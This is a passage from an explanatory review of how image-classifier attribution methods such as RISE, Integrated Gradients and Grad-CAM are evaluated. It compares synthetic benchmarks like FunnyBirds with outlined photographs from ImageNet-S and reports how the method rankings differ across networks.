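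The two changes also differed in size, since FunnyBirds already had random objects in the background, while SMERF went from plain black to a crowded stadium. Calculating pixel shares for the realistic birds and comparing whole elements in the stadium images would show how much the results depend on the scoring.

Better evidence comes from running the same methods on both kinds of data. You did this with the same three network designs, ResNet-50, VGG16 and ViT-B/16. The experiments measured the effect of repainting each part or replacing its texture on FunnyBirds, and of deleting each of 16 patches on ImageNet photographs. The scores are average rank correlations between the map and these effects. GradientSHAP, also called Expected Gradients, resembles Integrated Gradients but averages over many baselines.

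| Method | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.271 | 0.242 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.226 | 0.236 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.197 | 0.341 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.019 | 0.098 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.045 | −0.015 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.49, which could easily arise by chance with only six methods. The same two methods rank lowest on both datasets, but among the other four, RISE falls from first to last and DeepLIFT rises from last to first. These results are some evidence that a very poor score on FunnyBirds carries over to photographs, but little evidence that first place does.

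The difference between repainting and deletion may explain some of the change in rankings, but probably not all of it. When Hesse and colleagues removed parts instead of repainting them, RISE still beat Integrated Gradients on average over the same three network designs, with a correctness of 0.69 against 0.64. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients beat RISE, even though that test also used deletion. However, RISE used 6,000 masks in the original FunnyBirds test and only 512 in the ImageNet test, so the settings were not identical.

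Broader findings seem to carry over better than exact rankings. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024), which applied a similar deletion test to 23 methods on ImageNet, found that networks designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones. It also found that Integrated Gradients can beat perturbation methods and methods based on class activation maps, and that the signs of attributions matter more than researchers had assumed. All three findings resemble results from FunnyBirds, but they aren't independent confirmation because both benchmarks come from the same research group and use the same basic idea.

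The network's effect on scores in FunnyBirds only partly matches its effect on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 in FunnyBirds and also in You's ImageNet test, where the scores were 0.40 and 0.19. The transformer ranked between the two in FunnyBirds but last on ImageNet, at 0.12.

### Photographs with outlined objects

Photographs with hand-drawn outlines seem to be a natural alternative to synthetic images. Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks with 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with an outline for each object. Most of the networks were modern transformers, which few synthetic benchmarks have covered.

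Each map received two scores. The first records whether the map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. The second is the share of total absolute attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline.

| Network | Grad-CAM: brightest pixel in box | Grad-CAM: share in outline | VarGrad: share in outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
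| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM looks perfect on three networks by the first score, but it puts only 51% to 60% of its attribution on the object in those networks. The boxes are so large and central that a fixed bright spot in the middle of every image would score well without access to the network.

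The photographs revealed a failure that a test on ResNet-50 alone would have missed. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel landed in the box less often than a random pixel would. This network mixes information from the whole image into every location, so a location in its last feature map no longer corresponds closely to the same place in the photograph. Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of the features varied about half as much across the image in EfficientViT as in Swin-B. This supports the view that the map was wrong, rather than that the network used the background.

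The rankings of attribution methods correlated weakly between networks, even on identical photographs. On the brightest-pixel score, the average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, and between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A synthetic benchmark and a photographic one can therefore disagree just because they used different networks.

The outline still records only where the object is. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) collected eight datasets for testing attribution maps, from pet photographs to lung scans. In three of them, the ground truth is the object's foreground, which they acknowledge is a proxy for what a person would mark. They evaluate a map's agreement with these masks separately from its fidelity to the model.

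Good masks can take a lot of work to make. For the lung scans, up to four radiologists marked each scan, and a nodule counted only if at least half of them agreed. The masks exist only for scans with nodules, so they can't be used to test an explanation of the answer "no nodule". Many shape benchmarks have the same gap.

One can check whether a network uses an object's surroundings by keeping the object and replacing the background. One test of 72 networks did this with ImageNet-9, a collection made for such swaps, to find cases in which the network switched to the class associated with the new background. For such an image, a map that stays inside the object's outline gets a high score for the share of attribution on the object, although it leaves out the background evidence that the network used.

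The same swap could make outlined photographs a better test. Researchers could score only images where a new background leaves the prediction unchanged and lowers the class probability by less than, for example, 0.20. You uses that threshold to identify reliance on the background. This filter would remove the images where the mask most clearly fails. In the remaining images, the object and the background could still each be enough for the prediction, and the outline would still not show which part of the object mattered.

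One standard metric that needs no outline was uninformative here. Nishankar and colleagues altered random sets of 224 pixels and checked whether the change in the output matched the attribution on those pixels. Every method's average correlation was between −0.07 and 0.09, and the test did not distinguish between the methods. Each set makes up less than 0.5% of the image, so the changes in the output may have been too small to measure reliably. Altering larger sets might work better, but it would also make the images less like the training data.

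### Running a controlled test and a photographic one

Hesse and colleagues recommend evaluating new methods on their controlled images and, separately, on natural images. The case for doing both is strong, because a controlled test can establish what the network used but may miss problems caused by real textures. Photographs include those textures, but the right answer is then uncertain.

Running both kinds of test is most useful when their results conflict. A method that does well on a controlled test and badly on outlined photographs may fail on realistic images, or it may correctly show that the network uses the object's surroundings. Swapping the backgrounds helps distinguish these explanations. A method with the opposite results probably marks conspicuous objects whatever the network does, as LeGrad seemed to do on DINO.

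Both tests should use the same network design, settings and treatment of signs, or a difference between their results will be hard to interpret. It also makes sense to run the controlled test first, because there is little point in running a slow method through the second test if it has already failed the first. In the ImageNet-S study, occlusion took 11 seconds per image, or about three hours for 1,000 images on one network.

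That last step assumes that failure on an easy test is decisive. Yang and Kim support this with a prediction about harder images, but a stronger argument needs no prediction. If interventions prove that a network relies on a box and ignores a letter, a map that mostly marks the letter is wrong about that network. The method therefore doesn't work for all image classifiers, even if its maps look sensible on photographs.

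A sound method can still fail because of a black baseline, an element smaller than a cell of the map, or an error in the software. The failure may also be specific to one type of network. Grad-CAM++'s brightest pixel fell in the box on 97% of the ImageNet-S images with ResNet-50 but on only 49% with ViT-B/16, so a failure with ViT-B/16 is weak evidence about how a method performs with ResNet-50.

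A researcher can check whether the baseline, a small element or the choice of network caused a method to fail the controlled test by changing that factor and running the test again. If the method still fails on the network it is supposed to explain, a high score on outlined photographs is no reason to trust it.
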